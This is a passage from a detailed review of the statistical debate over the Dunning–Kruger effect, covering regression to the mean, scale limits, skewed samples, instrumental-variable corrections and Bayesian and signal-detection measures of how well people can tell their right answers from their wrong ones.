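Kruger and Dunning could reply that their explanation doesn't cover tasks where no answer seems right, and that a student facing obscure questions about a university may know she is guessing. The results don't show that weak students have good insight, because the whole group's guesses may just happen to lie near the weak students' scores on a hard quiz and near the strong students' scores on an easy one. If so, the strong students' accuracy in 1999 doesn't prove they had insight either.

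### Groups with many weak students and few strong ones

Krajč and Ortmann wanted to explain the lopsided errors without assuming optimism. They pointed out that most of the early studies used students at Cornell, which admitted only 29% of its applicants. If talent in the general population follows a bell curve, students at such a university come from the far upper end of the curve, where it falls steadily. The group would therefore include many people near the bottom of its own range and very few near the top.

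A small example from their paper shows why this might matter. Of 15 students, 8 have the lowest of four skill levels, 4 the next, 2 the next and 1 the highest. Each student is most likely to place herself at her correct level, and otherwise is equally likely to err upwards or downwards, by one level or two. But nobody can place herself below the lowest level or above the highest, so the 8 weakest students can err only upwards and the strongest only downwards.

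Krajč and Ortmann removed the impossible errors and rescaled the remaining probabilities. A student at the lowest level then has a 46% chance of judging herself correctly, a 34% chance of placing herself one level too high and a 20% chance of two levels too high. On average she overrates herself by about three-quarters of a level, and the strongest student underrates herself by the same amount. Because the group has eight students at the lowest level and only one at the highest, it overrates itself by about 0.4 levels on average. The group therefore looks optimistic, although its members' errors lean towards optimism only where the scale limits how far they can underrate themselves.

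They added that grades do little to help weak students judge themselves. Between 1965 and 2000, the share of A grades at Cornell rose from 17.5% to 40%. When so many students get As, it is harder to tell from a grade how a student compares with others.

Schlösser and colleagues replied that universities admit students for many reasons besides talent, so skill among their students is probably close to a bell curve. Feld and colleagues report that Schlösser's group also calculated that even a strongly skewed group would produce only a small part of the observed pattern. Greenberg and Cobeta's results support the same conclusion, since they recruited adults from across the United States rather than students at a selective university.

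### Predictions that cannot go below 0 or above 100

The limits of the scale are central to Magnus and Peresetsky's argument and a small part of Krajč and Ortmann's. A student who usually scores 97 out of 100 can't overestimate herself by more than three points, but she can underestimate herself by much more. A student who usually scores 3 is in the opposite position. Random errors will therefore look like modesty at the top of the scale and overconfidence at the bottom.

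Magnus and Peresetsky tested this idea with 665 economics students in Moscow who took a statistics exam between 2016 and 2019. The exam had two parts, each worth 50 points. After handing in the first part, and before seeing the second, students predicted their total grade. Anyone whose prediction came within three points of the grade earned a bonus point. 97% of students took part.

The students predicted 38.6 on average and scored 39.8, so they were not overconfident as a group. Magnus and Peresetsky then adjusted the predictions so that each year's average prediction equalled its average grade, which removed any shared optimism or pessimism.

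Their model starts from the prediction that a student would make if the scale had no ends:

unlimited prediction = actual grade + random error

The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so before the limits apply, students at every level are right on average. In the simplest version, any prediction below 0 becomes 0 and any above 100 becomes 100. Statisticians call such data "censored". But real students don't predict exactly 0 or 100, so a second version replaces each out-of-range prediction with a number a random distance inside the limit it crossed.

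The model then has three unknowns: the spread of the ordinary errors, the spread of the distances students keep from the bottom of the scale, and the spread of the distances they keep from the top. Magnus and Peresetsky first estimated these by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the students' actual predictions most probable. The estimated spread of the errors was 12.7 points, which is close to the raw data, where the gap between prediction and grade had a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points in every year.

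With errors of that size, the limits of the scale affect few students. A student who scores 40 has less than one chance in a thousand of wanting to predict a number below 0. The model produces some overestimation among the weakest students and some underestimation among the strongest, but its curve fits poorly at high grades. Magnus and Peresetsky attribute the poor fit to a shortage of data, because only 14% of the students scored above 60.

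They got their "near-perfect" fit differently, by choosing the three values that brought the model's curve as close as possible to a smoothed line through the data. This required the model to assume a spread of errors of 29.6 points, more than twice the spread of the students' actual errors. For strong students who score 80, the model's formula implies an average prediction of about 78 with the maximum-likelihood values, but about 69 with the curve-fitting values.

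The model can therefore match how widely the students' predictions scatter or how their average prediction changes with their grade, but not both. Something besides the limits probably pulled strong students' predictions down. One possible cause is regression of the kind in the first example. The students made their predictions halfway through, so luck in the second part, which the model leaves out, affected their grades but couldn't affect their predictions.

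Magnus and Peresetsky wrote in a 2021 working paper, also called *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, that the model "fits the data perfectly". In the published article, they changed this to "almost perfectly" but kept the figure of 29.6 and the conclusion that the effect is a statistical artefact.

The limits of a scale affect some measures more than others. On the 1999 logic test, students in the bottom quarter got nearly half the questions right, so they had plenty of room to guess their score too low. But their average rank was so close to the bottom that they had very little room to underestimate it. The limits of the scale could therefore explain part of their error about rank but hardly any of their error about score.

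### Random numbers and "autocorrelation"

In 2016, Edward Nuhfer and colleagues drew the charts from random numbers, which removed self-knowledge altogether. In Social Science Space's *Unskilled But Aware* (2023), the mathematician Eric Gaze, who worked with Nuhfer, describes a later simulation that gave each of 1,154 imaginary people a random test score and a random guess about their rank. The bottom quarter's true percentile ranks averaged 12.5 and their guesses averaged 50, an overestimate of 37.5 percentile points "without any humans involved."

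On the 1999 logic test, the bottom quarter of students overestimated their rank by 49.5 points. Random guesses, each raised by 12 points for optimism, would produce the same figure. They would also make the top quarter underestimate their rank by 25.5 points, compared with about 18 in the real results. Students who had no idea of their rank but were moderately optimistic about it would therefore produce results fairly close to the real ones. This explanation fits the grammar test poorly, because students' guesses there did follow their scores to some extent.

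*The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (Fix, 2022) drew a much stronger conclusion from the same kind of simulation. If a person's test score is *x* and her self-assessment is *y*, her error is *y* − *x*, and the 1999 charts in effect compare that error with *x*. Fix argued that the charts partly correlate the test score with itself, since *x* appears on both sides of the comparison. If *x* and *y* are unrelated random numbers with the same spread, *y* − *x* and *x* have a correlation of about −0.71. Fix concluded that the effect "has nothing to do with human psychology."

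The first reader to comment on the essay identified its main problem, which is that Fix treats random self-assessments as data with no Dunning–Kruger effect. If self-assessments are random, people know nothing about how well they did, and the low scorers really do overestimate themselves. The effect would be absent if people knew their own scores.

A broken bathroom scale is a simpler example. If it reads 70 kg whoever steps on it, it overstates the weight of lighter people and understates the weight of heavier people. Because each error is the reading minus the true weight, a plot of error against true weight would include true weight on both axes and show a strong negative correlation. The errors would still be real, and they would come from a fault in the scale.

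Having *x* on both sides does not guarantee a correlation either. In Greenberg and Cobeta's simulation of unbiased guesses, each person's self-assessment was her score plus random error. Subtracting the score left only the random error, which was unrelated to the score. The correlation appears when self-assessments rise more slowly than performance, and how much they rise is a question about psychology. "Autocorrelation" is also a confusing name for this correlation, because statisticians normally use the word for the correlation of a series with its own earlier values.

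Fix's argument does work against the narrower claim that the unskilled have *less* insight than everyone else. Random numbers, which represent people who all have equally little insight, produce a chart like those of 1999, so such a chart can't show this. But the overestimation can still do harm whatever its cause. The statistician Andrew Gelman observes in IASE's *Statisticians React to the News* that even if regression to the mean explained all of the overestimation, it would be worth knowing that people with low ability overestimate themselves.

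### Why a possible explanation is not yet the right one

Many of these critics show that the pattern can appear without a special deficit among the unskilled, then conclude that none exists. Magnus and Peresetsky, for example, infer from the fit of their model that the effect "does not reflect human nature." That doesn't follow, because a real deficit could produce the same pattern.

Suppose the test in the first example involved no luck, but weak students in the class mistook many of their wrong answers for right ones. Those who scored 4 thought on average that they got 7.85, and those who scored 16 thought they got 16.15. The averages on the researcher's chart would be exactly the same as before, but the dual-burden explanation would now be true. Luck, optimism and a real deficit could also each produce part of the pattern in the same class.

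Krueger and Mueller preferred their account as more "parsimonious", since chance and optimism exist in any case and a special deficit is an extra assumption. Parsimony is a good reason not to count the 1999 chart as evidence of a deficit, but it isn't evidence against one. Greenberg and Cobeta also prefer the simpler account, though they accept that Kruger and Dunning's explanation "might still be true".

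Sorting students by their scores on another test would help distinguish the two imaginary classes. Every group in the class with luck would then overestimate by about two points, while the weak students in the class with a real deficit would still overestimate the most.

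## Large data sets analysed with corrections for chance

Luck makes low scorers look more overconfident than they are, so a fair test of the Dunning–Kruger pattern has to allow for it. Some researchers do this by measuring skill twice, and others by looking for signs of poor insight that luck should not produce. Their results range from a large effect to almost none, and in 2026 two researchers reported that the most able people were the most overconfident. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers define the effect differently.

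### Measuring skill twice

Grouping students by their scores on a second test removes the false pattern that luck on the first one creates. But luck on the second test still puts some students in the wrong group, which makes any real difference in overestimation between weak and strong students look smaller. Suppose overestimation really falls by 0.3 points with each extra point of skill. If skill and luck vary as much as in the imaginary class described earlier, grouping by the second score would show a fall of only 0.21 points.

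Feld and colleagues remove this second distortion with a method that economists call instrumental variables. They use the second score to predict the first, then measure how overestimation changes with the *predicted* score. The calculation comes down to one formula:

corrected slope = covariance of overestimation and second score ÷ covariance of the two scores

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The variance of skill in this class is 9, and the two scores have only skill in common, so their covariance is also 9. The covariance of overestimation and the second score is −0.3 × 9, or −2.7. Dividing this by 9 gives −0.3, the right answer.

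Feld and colleagues tried this with economics students at Maastricht University, who predicted their grade on a scale from 0 to 10 four weeks before an exam. Anyone who came within a quarter of a point entered a draw for a €20 voucher. The researchers used each student's average first-year grade, which usually covered eight courses, as the second measure of skill. The 67 students with complete records expected 7.07 on average and got 6.45.

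Overestimation fell by 0.77 points with each extra point on the exam before the correction, and by 0.60 points with each extra point of skill after it. Luck had exaggerated the pattern, but most of it remained. The corrected equation implies that a student at the 10th percentile of skill overestimated their score by about 1.8 points, while one at the 90th underestimated theirs by 0.2. Feld and colleagues give 1.41 for the weaker student, but their coefficients produce 1.8. Replying to critics in The Psychologist, Dunning wrote that the effect had "survived quite well", and that he and his colleagues now use the technique whenever they can.

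The correction works only if luck in the first-year grades was unrelated to both luck on the exam and overconfidence. Feld and colleagues think the first condition holds, because students earned the last of those grades eight months before the exam. The second is less certain, since a lucky first year could make a student overconfident. That would hide part of the pattern, so they treat 0.60 as a minimum.

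The result is good evidence that weaker students overestimated their grades more, but it doesn't show why. A slope of −0.60 means that students' expectations rose by only 0.40 points for each extra point of skill. The slope could have been the same if all the students had been equally unsure how they would do and had therefore predicted something close to a typical grade. They also made their predictions before the exam, so a failure to notice mistakes on it can't have inflated those predictions.

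### Do weak performers' errors vary more?

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for something that neither shared optimism nor regression to the mean should produce. If less able people have a vaguer idea of their ability, their self-ratings should vary more widely. Gignac and Zajenkowski checked this with the Glejser test, which has three steps:

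1. Find the straight line that best predicts people's self-ratings from their measured ability.
2. Record how far each person's self-rating is from the line, ignoring whether it is too high or too low.
3. Correlate these distances with ability.

In one study, 929 people took an intelligence test and rated their own intelligence by marking one of 25 boxes. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, reports a correlation of −0.05 between test scores and the distance of self-ratings from the regression line. A negative correlation means that the self-ratings of less able people lie further from the line, but this one was so close to zero that errors were about equally large at every level of ability.

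*Less-Intelligent and Unaware* reports the same test for four measures of intelligence. The correlation was −0.17 for verbal intelligence. For general, numerical and spatial intelligence, it was between −0.06 and 0.04, which is too close to zero to count as evidence of an effect.

The Glejser test has a serious weakness. If every weak student believed she was average, they would all be overestimating their ability, but their self-ratings would not vary, so the test would miss the error that Kruger and Dunning described. Gignac himself questioned in 2022 whether the test was valid for this purpose.

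### Does the line bend?

Gignac and Zajenkowski's other test concerns the shape of the line relating self-ratings to measured ability. Regression to the mean flattens the line and shared optimism raises it, but in the simplest case neither bends it. If the least able people know especially little about their own ability, however, their self-ratings should hardly change with ability, so the line should start almost flat and get steeper as ability rises.

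To look for such a bend, researchers fit the equation

self-rating = *a* + *b* × ability + *c* × ability²

and check whether *c* is above zero. Gignac and Zajenkowski found no bend, and concluded that there was no sign of the effect.

Hiller argues that they may have lost it when they converted the 25 boxes into IQ scores. They treated box 20 as an IQ of 135, which is higher than 99% of people. Hiller thinks that someone who marks box 20 out of 25 more likely means that she is smarter than about 80% of people, which is an IQ of about 112. They also treated box 10 as an IQ of 85, while Hiller would treat it as 96. If a person with an IQ of 84.5 marked box 10, the original conversion would give an overestimate of half a point, while Hiller's would give one of 11.5 points.

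Stretching or squeezing one end of a scale can create a bend or hide one. Hiller doesn't know what people had in mind when they marked the boxes, and recommends asking them for percentiles instead.

Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden (2023) repeated the analysis with a nationally representative survey from the United States and found a small bend, which improved the fit by 1.1% when included. Their measure of self-rated intelligence came from only two questions, one with six possible answers and one with four. Hiller warns that this measure has a similar scaling problem.

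### Eighteen tests of the same children

*Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) used much better measures of ability. Its data came from a study that has followed about 17,000 people born in the United Kingdom in one week of 1970. For 4,429 of them, the researchers combined up to 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 into one measure of ability, and answers to seven questions from ages 10 and 16 into one self-rating. One question asked whether "I am clever" applied very much, somewhat or not at all.

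The correlation between ability and self-rating was 0.50, and the relationship was curved. The table compares the best-fitting straight line with the best-fitting curve, using the coefficients that Adamecz and colleagues report. Ability and self-ratings are both in standard deviations from the average. The last column gives the rise in self-rating per standard deviation of ability at that point on the curve.

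| Ability | Self-rating, straight line | Self-rating, curve | Steepness of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.00 | −0.75 | 0.08 |
| −1 | −0.50 | −0.55 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
| +1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| +2 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

Among the least able children, self-ratings barely changed with ability, as the dual-burden explanation predicts. But the curve is above the straight line only for about the lowest 10% and the highest 20% of children in ability, and the gap is larger for the most able. So the bend comes at least as much from very able children rating themselves highly as from the least able overrating themselves.

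The straight line accounts for 25.0% of the variation in self-ratings and the curve for 27.6%. Adamecz and colleagues call this a 10% improvement, because 2.6 is about a tenth of 25. They compare the 10% with the 1.1% that Dunkel's group found, and with the 2–4% that Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed as the smallest effect that matters. If those figures are percentage points of the total variation, as is usual, they should be compared with 2.6 instead. The effect is then still larger than the one Dunkel's group found, but only just large enough to matter by Gignac and Zajenkowski's standard.

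When Adamecz and colleagues left out the top and bottom 10% of children, the bend remained, although among boys alone it was too weak to distinguish from zero. Girls rated themselves about 0.3 standard deviations lower than boys of the same ability, but the bend was similar for both.

The self-rating questions may explain part of this pattern. If they distinguished confident children from very confident ones better than they distinguished unconfident children from very unconfident ones, the line would look flat at the bottom whatever the children believed.

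### How many people the bend affects

In *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2024), Gignac tried to work out how many people such a bend affects. He compared a straight line with a flexible curve that follows the average self-rating at each level of ability. Where the curve is above the line, people overestimate themselves by more than the line predicts.

In two samples of about 3,500 people each, who took tests of grammar and logical reasoning, this extra overestimation reached at most 7 to 9 percentile points. It affected only about seven people (0.2%) in each sample, all of whom had scored no better than chance. Gignac concluded that researchers are unlikely ever to find a clear and meaningful effect in an appreciable part of the population. Jansen and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their own model that low performers are less sensitive to evidence about their performance.

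Gignac's 0.2% includes only overestimation beyond the straight line. Many more people can overestimate themselves while staying close to that line.

### Why the studies disagree

These researchers disagree partly because they define the effect differently. For Feld and colleagues, it means that overconfidence falls as skill rises. They fitted a straight line, found that it sloped steeply, and reported a large effect. Gignac and Zajenkowski would have counted the same line as no effect because it doesn't bend.

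A straight line doesn't rule out a deficit among weak performers either. In the second imaginary class described earlier, weak students mistook many of their wrong answers for right ones, and strong students hardly ever did. Yet the average guesses fell on a straight line, so the test for a bend would have missed the deficit.

The range of ability in a sample also matters. In a representative sample of 929 people, only about 21 would have an IQ below 70, and one or two would be as low as 55. A sample of that size can show little about people with the lowest ability, and a sample of university students would include even fewer of them.

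Random errors in measuring ability blur a real bend, which may be one reason Adamecz and colleagues found a larger one with 18 tests. But a test that measures low ability especially badly can create a false bend. If people guess every answer, their scores are almost all luck, so their self-ratings can't be expected to follow their scores and the line goes flat at the bottom. Gignac found reliabilities of only about 0.40 at the extremes of his samples. Dropping the lowest scorers, as Adamecz and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

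### Sorting people by what they expect

*Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (Dawson and de Meza, 2026), accepted by *Psychological Review* in May 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion from Kruger and Dunning. *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (Dawson and de Meza, 2026) explains the correction for chance. If researchers group people by their *estimates* instead of their scores, lucky and unlucky people balance out in each group, because people can't allow for luck they don't know about.

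But grouping by estimates has the opposite problem. Suppose students in the first imaginary class don't know their skill exactly, so their guesses also contain random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. Many students with high guesses will then have guessed high partly by chance. If a researcher groups the class by guess, each extra point guessed will go with only half a point more on the test, so students with high guesses will seem the most overconfident. Grouping the same class by score will make the weak students seem the most overconfident. Both conclusions are wrong, because optimism in this class is unrelated to skill.

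The same thing can happen in real data. *Choosing Complexity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people estimated their scores on a Raven test, which consists of visual pattern puzzles. It reports a correlation of 0.71 between estimates and scores, and of −0.37 between scores and overconfidence (estimate minus score). These figures imply a correlation of about +0.39 between estimates and overconfidence. So low scorers were more overconfident than high scorers, but people with high estimates were also more overconfident than people with low ones.

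Dawson and de Meza reanalysed data on several thousand people from one of the largest modern replications of the 1999 tests, allowing for randomness in both scores and estimates. People with higher expectations performed better but were also more overconfident. A press release from the University of Bath, where Dawson works, describes this as the Dunning–Kruger effect "the wrong way round", meaning that the most able people were the most overconfident.

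That conclusion depends on how much of the variation in scores and estimates is random. Researchers can't learn this from one score and one estimate per person, so they need repeated measurements or an assumption. They also have to decide what counts as random. If Maria guesses too high because she mistook wrong answers for right ones, her error is the overconfidence that Kruger and Dunning wanted to explain, and a correction that treats it as noise could remove it. The paper is only months old and seems to have drawn no published reply.

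### Overconfidence as a signal of ability

Dawson and de Meza also have a theory of why people are overconfident. The biologist Robert Trivers had argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, because someone who believes her own exaggerations shows no sign of lying. Dawson and de Meza object that this doesn't explain why anyone would believe her, since if most people exaggerate sincerely, listeners should learn to ignore sincere claims.

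They answer that self-belief is less dangerous for able people. They compare it to a peacock's tail. A large tail is so heavy that only a healthy bird can survive with one, which makes it a reliable sign of health. Similarly, a novice driver with complete faith in her driving is likely to have a crash, while a nearly expert driver with the same faith usually avoids one. Able people also gain more from being believed, because they can make better use of the opportunities that confidence brings.

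A made-up example shows how this could keep confidence informative. Suppose great self-belief gains an able person 10 points through opportunities and loses her 4 through mistakes, while a less able person gains 6 and loses 8. Great self-belief then benefits only the able person overall, so listeners have good reason to think confident people are able. Once listeners expect exaggeration, they discount everyone's claims, and an able person who describes herself accurately will seem less able than she is.

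Dawson and de Meza use the same theory to explain loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than we value equal gains. Loss aversion makes overconfident people more cautious, which limits the harm they do to themselves. It doesn't prevent all of the harm, because the right amount of caution varies with the situation. Other people mostly can't see this caution, so the overconfident still come across as confident. In the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, the researchers warn that trying to remove both overconfidence and loss aversion could do more harm than good.

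Dawson and de Meza's theory and Trivers's both predict that confidence persuades people, so evidence of this would not favour one over the other. Confidence can also be a useful signal even if able people are not more *over*confident, as long as confident people are more able on average. The correlation of 0.29 that Zell and Krizan found suggests that they are. Dawson and de Meza's more distinctive prediction is that able people exaggerate more, and the evidence for it is the reanalysis, which relies on uncertain assumptions about randomness.

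### Asking about knowledge in general

Most of the 1999 tests asked students how they had done on questions they had just answered. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* that Alexander Hall and Kevin Smith asked a broader question of 1,985 students who took an introductory politics course between 2018 and 2023. The students rated their knowledge of American politics from 0 to 10, where 10 meant they felt able to run a presidential campaign. They also took a 42-question test, on which they averaged about 60%.

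The students gave themselves modest ratings. About a third took the test first, but this did not lower their ratings. Hall and Smith concluded that people who know little about politics are well aware of it. They suggested that asking people about a particular test prompts them to assume they did better than average, while asking about a whole subject does not.

But their main measure can't support that conclusion. They sorted the students into fifths by test score and again by self-rating, then subtracted one position from the other. The average position is about 3 in both rankings, so the average difference will be close to zero even if every student greatly overrates herself. Their second measure compared each student's score and self-rating with the group averages, and it has the same flaw. The modest ratings are still informative, but their accuracy is hard to judge, because a 4 out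 of 10 on a scale that ends with running a campaign doesn't correspond to any particular test score.

A study of Covid knowledge by Claessens and colleagues also suggests that general questions don't always lead people to rate themselves modestly. They gave 2,043 hospital visitors a quiz, then asked them to rate their knowledge of Covid out of 10. The bottom quarter got about 35% of the questions right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated themselves close to 7. When asked how certain they were of each answer, however, the worst performers were considerably less certain than the best.

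McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, cite that study as a reason to ask about confidence in each answer. In January 2022, they asked 537 adults in the United Kingdom 30 true-or-false questions about viruses, vaccines and probability. Participants rated their confidence after each answer at one of four levels, from "not at all" to "very" confident. To stop high scorers from seeming more confident just because they had more right answers, the researchers averaged each person's confidence separately for right and wrong answers, then gave the two averages equal weight.

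Confidence rose with knowledge (a correlation of 0.26). On the four-point scale, fitted confidence rose from 2.0 for the lowest scorer, who got 28% of the questions right, to 2.7 for the highest, who got 97%. People who were more sceptical of official information about Covid knew somewhat less, but were also slightly less confident in their answers (a correlation of −0.12).

An earlier study by Teovanović and colleagues had suggested the opposite. It measured how much people overestimated their knowledge by comparing a single self-rating with their score on a nine-question test. Those who overestimated their knowledge were slightly less likely to follow Covid guidelines. McIntosh and colleagues argue that researchers should not use such differences, because they almost always make low scorers look overconfident.

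The results count strongly against the popular picture of the sceptic as someone who knows little and is sure of everything. They are weaker evidence about committed sceptics, since only 4% of the sample leaned towards scepticism overall and 93% had received a vaccine. They also don't show that low scorers were well calibrated. Someone who is "a little confident" in answers that are mostly wrong may still be too confident, and verbal ratings can't be compared directly with a percentage of right answers.

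### Choosing the question to fit the purpose

The best question for researchers to ask depends on what someone needs to know. For example, a teacher who wants to warn students before an exam needs to know how far weak students overestimate their grades, whatever the cause. By Feld and colleagues' equation, a student whose skill is worth a grade of 4.5 expects about 6.3. The pass mark is 5.5, so she expects to pass an exam she will probably fail.

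An employer hears how confident applicants are but can't see their ability, so she needs to know how well people with a given level of confidence usually perform. Grouping people by their confidence therefore makes sense for her. She should discount very confident claims somewhat even if Dawson and de Meza are wrong about why people make them.

Fleming and Lau pointed out that researchers cannot tell whether weak performers are unusually bad at noticing their mistakes unless they know how confident people are in each answer.

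## Whether poor performers can tell their right answers from their wrong ones

According to the dual-burden explanation, weak performers overrate themselves because they can't recognize their wrong answers. Some researchers test this by working backwards from people's guesses about their total scores. Others ask people how confident they are in each answer. With both methods, weak performers seem worse than strong ones at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Researchers disagree about whether the difference is larger than we would expect from their low scores, and whether it makes them guess too high.

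### A model of someone estimating her own score

Jansen and colleagues modelled a person who makes sensible use of imperfect information. She starts with a belief about her ability. After each question she judges whether her answer was right, and these judgments are wrong at a rate called ε (epsilon). She then updates her belief using Bayes' rule, a formula for how much each piece of evidence should change a belief.

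Suppose Maria thinks she is equally likely to be a strong student, who gets 80% of questions right, or a weak one, who gets 40% right. She judges that one of her answers is right. If she never misjudges an answer, a strong student is twice as likely as a weak one to reach this judgment, so her belief that she is strong rises from 50% to 67%.

Now suppose she misjudges 40% of her answers. A strong student would judge an answer right with probability

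0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

The first part covers right answers she recognizes, and the second covers wrong answers she takes for right. The sum for a weak student is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Maria can now learn very little from the judgment, because strong and weak students would make it almost equally often.

| ε | Belief that she is strong, after judging an answer right | After judging an answer wrong |
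|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 54% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

In the full model, ability can take any value, and people's starting beliefs about it follow a bell curve. The chance of a right answer depends on ability and on the difficulty of the question:

chance of a right answer = 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

It never falls below 0.2, because a person who guesses among five options is right one time in five.

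Even when ε is zero, low scorers in this model overestimate their scores and high scorers underestimate theirs, because a short test doesn't fully override a starting belief. A more optimistic starting belief raises everyone's estimates. A larger ε flattens the line that relates estimates to scores. When ε is 0.5, people judge their answers no better than chance, so everyone's estimate stays at the starting belief.

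Optimism and a moderately large ε can therefore reproduce the 1999 charts even if ε is the same for everyone. To express the dual-burden explanation, Jansen and colleagues let ε depend on the score:

ε = ε₀ − α × share of questions right

If α is above zero, low scorers misjudge more of their answers than high scorers do, so the line is flatter at the bottom than at the top.

### Two large replications

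The two versions of the model predict almost the same averages for the four quarters of a group, so a chart like those from 1999 can't distinguish them. Jansen and colleagues needed thousands of people to see the exact shape of the line, so in June 2019 they recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants answered 20 questions taken, as far as possible, from the original grammar or logic test, then guessed how many they had got right.

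| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average guess | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Best ε if it is the same for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Best ε if it varies, from a score of 0 to a score of 20 | 0.45 to 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.35 |
| BIC, same ε | 19,303.07 | 19,846.55 |
| BIC, varying ε | 19,274.29 | 19,797.82 |

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra number that researchers can adjust. Lower scores are better. On the logic test, letting ε vary improved the fit by about 57 points and added a penalty of about 8, so the BIC fell by 49. This drop is strong evidence that the line bends in the direction the dual-burden explanation predicts.

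But the bend is small. Letting ε vary reduced the squared gaps between the model's predictions and people's guesses by only 1.6% on the logic test and 1.0% on the grammar test. An earlier paper on the model, *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, found "only weak support" for a link between performance and metacognitive ability in two experiments.

The fitted values also suggest that strong performers have limited insight. On the logic test, someone with no right answers would do no better than chance at judging her answers, while someone with a perfect score would still misjudge about a third of hers. Few people score at either extreme, and between scores of 5 and 15, ε falls only from 0.46 to 0.39. So most of the flatness of the line comes from poor insight that weak and strong performers share, and a smaller part comes from the difference in insight between them.

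In *The Dunning-Kruger effect revisited*, a commentary in the same journal, Mazor and Fleming (2021) credited the study with new insight into what drives the effect. The study's data are much better than the 1999 data, but it reaches its conclusion about single answers indirectly.

### What a guess about the total leaves open

Jansen and colleagues inferred ε from people's guesses about their total scores, without asking which answers they thought were right. Other things can flatten the line in the same way. For example, someone who feels certain of her ability before a test will hardly change her mind afterwards, even if she recognizes every mistake. They also show that a narrower range of starting beliefs and a larger ε can produce almost identical predictions. Low scorers might therefore recognize their errors as well as anyone else but give them less weight. The researchers describe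 low performers as less sensitive to evidence because that covers both this possibility and a failure to recognize errors.

The model also assumes that people mistake wrong answers for right ones as often as they mistake right answers for wrong ones. The dual-burden explanation concerns only the first mistake. A weak student who is as bad at recognizing her right answers as her wrong ones lacks insight into her performance, but her difficulty isn't specific to wrong answers.

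Another difficulty is that the score is an imperfect measure of skill. A person who guesses all 20 answers gets 4 right on average, so the differences between people who score 3, 4 and 5 are largely due to luck, which by itself can flatten the line at the bottom. Careless participants would have the same effect. Jansen and colleagues excluded people who failed a check on the instructions or finished in under five minutes, but the results were much the same when they included everyone.

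Even a correct estimate of ε would not show whether weak students use everything they know when judging their answers. They guess more often, and nobody can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so their ε should be higher even if they do. Researchers need a measure that accounts for how much a person knows.

### Measuring discrimination answer by answer

When people rate their confidence in each answer, researchers can measure directly how well those ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. One simple measure is the correlation between confidence and being right. On Maria's 100-question test, where she rated her confidence in each answer as either 90% or 60%, the correlation is 0.20.

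Another measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. If we pick one of Maria's right answers and one of her wrong answers at random, the AUC is the chance that she was more confident in the right one, counting a tie as half. Maria's AUC is 0.60. A value of 0.5 would mean that her confidence was unrelated to whether she was right, and a value of 1 would mean that she was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

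Both measures depend heavily on how many answers a person gets right. Signal detection theory, developed to study how people detect faint signals, explains why. Suppose Maria takes a test with two options per question. Each question leaves her with an impression that favours one option, strongly or weakly. She chooses that option, and the strength of the impression determines her confidence. If she knows the subject well, her impressions usually favour the right option by a wide margin. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") expresses how clearly her impressions separate questions where the first option is right from questions where the second is right, relative to the random variation in those impressions.

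The table shows how well people with different amounts of knowledge would discriminate if their confidence reflected their impressions perfectly.

| *d′* | Share of answers right | AUC with perfect insight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |

The person who gets 69% right makes the best possible use of her impressions, but she is worse at telling her right answers from her wrong ones than the person who gets 84% right. Many of her right answers were lucky choices based on weak impressions, and those feel the same to her as her mistakes.

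Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau devised a measure called *meta-d′* to allow for this. It is the *d′* that a person with perfect insight would need to tell right answers from wrong ones as well as this person does. Suppose someone gets 84% of her answers right but has an AUC of only 0.66. Her *d′* is 2, but a person with perfect insight would need a *d′* of only 1 to match her AUC, so her *meta-d′* is 1. Her *metacognitive efficiency* is her *meta-d′* divided by her *d′*, or 0.5. The person who gets 69% right with the same AUC has an efficiency of 1.

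Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, checked 17 such measures on existing data. Three of the data sets, covering 970 people, included easier and harder versions of the same task. As the task got easier, the correlation rose by an average of 1.3 standard deviations, the AUC by 2.3 and *meta-d′* by 2.5. Efficiency fell by only about 0.2.

The same people did the easy and hard versions, so their underlying insight had presumably not changed. A researcher who compares weak and strong performers on a raw measure will therefore find an apparent deficit even if none exists.

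### A direct test with visual puzzles

Robert McIntosh's group at the University of Edinburgh has applied these methods to the Dunning–Kruger pattern. In *Wise Up* (McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues, 2019), people did simple tasks, either pointing at a dot or remembering where it had been. According to the group's later paper, *Skill and self-knowledge*, the less skilled people had less insight into their accuracy, but this did not explain why they overestimated it.

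In the later paper, the researchers tested reasoning. They registered their methods and predictions in advance, then gave puzzles to 151 current and former university students. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and the student chose which of two pieces completed it. The grid disappeared after 17 seconds.

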